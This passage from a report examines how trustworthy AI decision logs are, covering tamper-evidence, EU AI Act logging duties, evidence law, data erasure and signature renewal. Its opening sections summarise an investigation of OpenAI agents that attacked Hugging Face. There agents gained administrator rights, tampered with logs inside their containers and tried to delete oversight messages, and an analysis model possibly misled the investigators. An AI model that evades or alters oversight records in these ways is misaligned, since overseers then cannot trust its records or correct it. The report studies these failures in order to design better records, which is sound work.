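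Keeping transcripts outside the agents' containers was one protection that seems to have worked. Some agents found logs inside their own containers and realised that they could edit or delete them, but also correctly inferred that these were not the authoritative copies. A few tampered with them anyway, but the investigators found no agent that had altered the transcripts OpenAI kept elsewhere. This supports keeping a log where the recorded agent cannot reach it, though the agents could still affect what went into it.

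#### What the investigators could not establish

The message board was less well protected. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran it, so they could probably have changed or deleted messages. The investigators thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try to delete messages and fail. But they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy, so they could not rule it out. If somebody outside OpenAI had held a checkpoint of the board from 13 July, they could have settled the question by comparing hashes.

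The timing of events was also approximate, because the transcripts included only rough start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

There was also far too much text for the three investigators to read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators caught it making serious mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

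OpenAI also published its own account, in which it says that monitoring tools raised alerts about its agents' activity on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, but that it did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. It engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. OpenAI's account is not fully independent of the METR and Redwood report, because both drew on data from OpenAI's systems and OpenAI used the investigators' findings in its analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it.

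Hugging Face had its own evidence and published a separate report, which Fortune (2026) covered. Hugging Face said it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. This is stronger evidence than a match between two of OpenAI's own records, because Hugging Face was the victim and had no reason to protect OpenAI.

### How far the cases apply to AI decision records

| Case | Who controlled the record | Claim that failed or remained in doubt | What exposed the problem |
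|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon Z6III | The photographer had the camera, and Nikon could revoke its certificate | True | Horshack tested his own camera with pictures whose origin he knew |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Tesla had the full file, and the police had the car's computers | Complete | Deleted data and a delivery confirmation on the car |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI had both records | True and complete, and for the message board also unchanged | Odd results, the agents' recorded reasoning and a comparison of the two records |

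A signature best protects against an outsider editing a finished record, which was not the main trouble in any of these cases. The pug picture was already false when the camera signed it, as was the "REAL" command when the transcript recorded it. Tesla's data appear to have been accurate throughout, but for years nobody outside the company could read them.

In every case, it helped to have either a source outside the control of whoever controlled the record or a second trace of the same event. That is a reason to spend the station's money on a sealed flow meter and an early checkpoint before a stronger signature method.

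These three disputes are only partly comparable to disputes over AI decision records. A photograph's credentials, a crash snapshot and an agent's transcript have different purposes. None of the disputes depended on a weights digest or a policy digest, so they don't show how well those fields would work when a supplier suspects that someone has swapped its model. None involved an owner who rewrote a signed, hash-chained log during an outage, which is the main threat at the station.

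Horshack wanted to reveal a flaw, so he published his method and labelled the pug picture as his own. A forger would have kept quiet and chosen a more believable picture. The agents in OpenAI's tests made little effort to hide their intentions in their reasoning, and a more careful agent might leave an investigator much less to find. The three cases are known only because somebody found the problem, so they cannot show how often a false or incomplete record goes unnoticed.

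## What do laws and standards require, and would a court accept the record?

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs, but the owner of the invented pumping station could obey it and still have a log that settles little about valve V-12. The main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. "High-risk" is the Act's category for certain uses, such as hiring, and for AI in certain regulated products. The logs must be able to record events that help with three things:

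- spotting dangerous situations or substantial modifications of the system;
- the supplier's monitoring of the system after it is sold;
- the user's monitoring of the system in operation.

Article 12 of the Act lists specific fields that logs must contain for only one high-risk use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

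In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Articles 19 and 26(6) require both the provider (here the model's supplier) and the deployer (here the station's owner) to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The supplier has no copy because the model runs on the owner's computer, so only the owner's duty applies in practice. Under Article 21, an authority can demand logs from a provider that controls them, and Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities. Neither article gives the supplier a right to the owner's logs, so the supplier would need that right in its contract.

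Six months is a short time to keep a record that may be needed in a legal dispute. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data more than four years after the crash. The owner could delete record 4,182 in early December, while the supplier has to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

### What the Act leaves out

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not mention signatures, hashes, a weights digest, a policy digest or a log writer outside the operator's control. They don't require anyone to check whether any actions are missing from the log. An ordinary text file could probably satisfy them if it recorded the right events.

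The Act comes closest to requiring a weights digest when it refers to substantial modifications. If someone at the station loaded a different model, that might count as a substantial modification, and the log should then be able to record events that help identify it. The Act doesn't specify how, and a model name copied from a settings file might be enough. Whether the change counts as substantial could matter a great deal to the owner, because Article 25 treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

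Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. That phrase covers outside attackers, but not an owner who has the administrator's password.

Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records settle a given claim. The technical drafts are sometimes stricter than the law. AIMS, the draft framework for agents' identities, requires tamper-evident audit records. But Zhao also notes that a "MUST" in an Internet-Draft applies to software that implements the draft and creates no legal duty.

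### When the duties start, and for whom

The dates changed in July 2026, when the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The logging duties now apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and parts of critical infrastructure;
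- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices.

Many web pages and papers still give the original date for Annex III, August 2026. The *Article 12* page at artificialintelligenceact.eu has the new dates.

Some systems may never come under these duties. The Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that was put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private water company could therefore install a model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and have no logging duty under the Act.

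The station's duty also depends on the model's intended purpose, which the provider decides. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water. The European Union's 2026 regulation narrowed "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes those meant only for automation, efficiency or convenience. The model would probably be high-risk if the supplier sold it to protect the main from dangerous pressure, but probably not if the supplier sold it to save electricity, even though it could open the same valve.

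The 2026 regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's logging articles do not apply directly. A separate EU law on machinery requires control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" to be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and to keep the data for one year.

### Technical standards for logs

European standards are meant to fill in the detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that the company meets the part of the Act that the standard covers. The EU gave delays in these standards as one reason for the new dates.

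Two of the draft standards concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, reached the "draft international standard" stage in 2025, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment on the text. Its published scope covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use with a risk management system. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. An international standard does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the EU recognises it, so a company that followed ISO/IEC 24970 alone would still have to show that it met Article 12.

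### A stricter rule for cars

UN Regulation 157 shows what a more specific rule looks like. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and brake a car on certain roads while the driver does something else. Each car must have a "data storage system for automated driving", which records:

- when the system switches on or off, and how the driver switched it off;
- each request for the driver to take over, and the reason;
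- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as stopping when the driver does not respond;
- a detected collision, or a signal that triggers the car's crash recorder;
- a severe failure of the system or the car.

Later amendments added entries for lane changes. Each entry needs a date and a time accurate to within one second, and a reader must be able to identify the software version in use at that moment.

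| What an investigator would need | AI Act, most high-risk systems | UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Which model or software ran | No specific field | Software version for each entry |
| When it happened | No specific field | Date and time, to within one second |
| Protection against changes | No specific rule for logs | Required, but the method is open |
| A second writer | Not required | Not required |
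| How long the record lasts | At least six months | Until the storage is full, when new entries replace the oldest |

The data must also survive a crash of a specified severity and be readable through a standard connection, even if the car's main power has failed.

However, the regulation requires a record of whether the driver or the system was in control of the car, not of why the car steered left. The equivalent at the station would be a log of every switch between manual and automatic, every alarm and every software version. The log would help the supplier if a technician had switched to manual at 03:10, but it wouldn't contain the pressure reading or the rule that allowed V-12 to open.

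### Authenticity, reliability and weight

A record can be useful in court even if no law required it. Courts consider three separate questions, which are easy to confuse when a record has a valid signature.

| Question | Meaning for record 4,182 | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Is this the record the station's computer wrote? | Signature, matching hash, early checkpoint |
| Reliability | Does the system that wrote it produce accurate results? | Tests, calibration, fault reports |
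| Weight | How far should the judge or jury believe it? | Flow meter, other records, who had access |

US federal courts set a low bar for authenticity. The party offering the record needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Since 2017, two rules have made this possible without calling a witness:

- Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system. A qualified person certifies in writing that the process produces an accurate result.
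- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification, normally a comparison of hashes, shows that the copy matches the original.

At the station, an engineer could provide the first certificate, for the log, and a forensic examiner could provide the second, for a copy of the disk. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificates. According to the rules committee's notes, a certificate establishes only authenticity, so the other side can still object on other grounds. If the owner had rewritten the log on 3 June, the examiner's copy would match the rewritten disk.

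Hearsay rules restrict the use of statements made outside court. They are less of an obstacle for automatic records because US courts generally do not treat a purely machine-generated record as a person's statement. If a technician types a note such as "opened V-12 on the supervisor's orders", that is a person's statement, so the party offering it would need an exception, such as the one for business records.

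A signature can also stop verifying before a record reaches court, because people print, photograph and forward documents. In tests by Kodathala, an Ed25519 signature on a receipt image verified on the original file but failed after any compression, resizing or screenshot. A QR code containing an HMAC tag verified 94% of the time on average across eight kinds of handling, and none of 25 forgeries made with the wrong key passed. But only someone with the secret key can check that tag, so a court would have to trust the keyholder. The parties should keep the original file and treat any printout as a convenience copy.

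#### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment, which closed on 16 February 2026. Under the proposal, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. That standard includes sufficient facts and a reliable method reliably applied. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. Under the usual timetable, the rule could take effect on 1 December 2027 at the earliest.

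The rule would probably matter less for record 4,182, which mainly reports an event, than for any analysis of it. If the owner had a language model read all 8,640 records and offered in court its conclusion that "the controller malfunctioned", the rule would probably apply. This would be a sensible safeguard, because AI auditors in the experiments by Dai and colleagues badly overestimated the outside support for their evidence.

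#### The English presumption about computers

English courts, by contrast, have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A 1984 statute required prosecutors to prove that a computer was operating properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and the older common-law presumption applied again.

The Post Office Horizon cases showed the danger of presuming that a computer works correctly. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, relying on shortfalls shown by its Horizon accounting software. In 2019, in the civil case *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause such shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the software, could change branch accounts without the branch's knowledge. Parliament quashed many of the convictions in 2024. From January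 to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases.

The presumption hurts whoever lacks access to the computer. A branch operator needed evidence of faults to challenge it, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had the fault reports. The model's supplier would have the same problem at the pumping station if the owner relied on record 4,182. The record's signature would not help the supplier, which would need the harness's error logs, its update history and a list of everyone who could change the data. The supplier's contract should guarantee access to these.

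#### Time stamps and missing records

EU law offers a more limited presumption that is easier to justify. A "qualified" time-stamping service is one that meets legal requirements and has official approval. When such a service signs a hash, courts presume that the date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed since. If the station used one on 4 June, courts would presume that the log existed at that moment, but not that V-12 opened at 03:14 the day before.

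Under Rule 37(e), if a party loses electronic records it had a duty to preserve, a US federal court can order measures to make up for the harm. The court must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the records before it can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable. The rule applies to lost information, so it would not help the regulator with an opening that the harness never recorded. The owner should suspend any automatic deletion once it expects a dispute, even if the six months have passed.

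### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

A hash chain is meant to keep every record, but data protection law often requires organisations to delete personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, with exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. Most of the station's readings concern water and are not personal data, but the name of the technician who switched the valve to manual is, and so are the messages an office agent handles.

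Deleting a record outright would break the chain, but if the chain holds only a hash, the owner can delete the content kept elsewhere.

Kodathala does something similar in the aiAuthZ gateway and calls it "crypto-erasure". The gateway keeps old entries but clears their encrypted content, marks them as redacted and logs the redaction. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover a digest of each entry's content rather than the encrypted content. Crypto-erasure normally means destroying an encryption key so that nobody can read the data it protects. The gateway doesn't do this because it encrypts all its sensitive data under one master key, and destroying that key would erase everyone's data.

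Old backups may still contain the cleared content, and the master key would open them. Using a separate key for each person or record would avoid this, since destroying a key would make every copy of the data it encrypts unreadable, including those in backups.

Someone can still recover easily guessed content from the digest that remains, such as a technician's name if they have a staff list. Even a ten-digit phone number has only ten billion possible values, which a computer testing ten million hashes a second could work through in about 17 minutes. Kodathala's claim that cleared content becomes "unrecoverable" is therefore too strong for short or predictable messages.

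If the hash is salted, as in Farley's format, the owner can erase the content and the salt together, and the remaining hash is useless to anyone who has neither. But the regulator can then no longer check what the record contained. A sensible owner would keep names and messages out of the chain where possible, set a deletion date for the rest, and postpone deletion if a dispute begins.

A salted hash may still be personal data for an organisation that keeps the salt. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data stripped of identifying details can be personal data for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic way to identify the person. An outside custodian that holds only salted hashes might therefore have fewer duties than the organisation that keeps the salt.

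### Renewing signatures over decades

Water equipment can last for decades, but a signature may not stay reliable that long because certificates expire, companies close and signature methods become weaker. NIST proposed in its draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024) to disallow several of today's main methods after 2035, including EdDSA, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge signatures. If the regulator first checked record 4,182 in 2045, a valid Ed25519 signature alone might show very little, because a forger could have made it the week before.

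The remedy is to add new protection while the old protection still works:

1. A time-stamping service signs a hash of the record, its signature, the certificate and the revocation list from that time.
2. Before that service's own method weakens, another service signs the whole package with a stronger one.
3. The archive repeats this for as long as anyone might need the record.

The verifier in 2045 checks the newest time stamp first and works back to the original signature. Each time stamp shows that the layer beneath it existed before anyone could forge it. If the archive misses a renewal and the old method fails, a later time stamp cannot show that the record existed before forgery became possible.

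Renewal takes the station little work because a single time stamp on the Merkle root covers all 8,640 records. If the hash function weakens, the archive must hash the original records again with a new function, so it needs the full records, not just their old hashes. If the owner has erased content, the archive can protect only the remaining digest.

Somebody also has to do this work after the people involved have left. Article 18 of the AI Act requires each EU country to decide how technical documentation will remain available if a provider goes bankrupt within the ten-year retention period. Articles 19 and 26(6) contain no such rule for logs.
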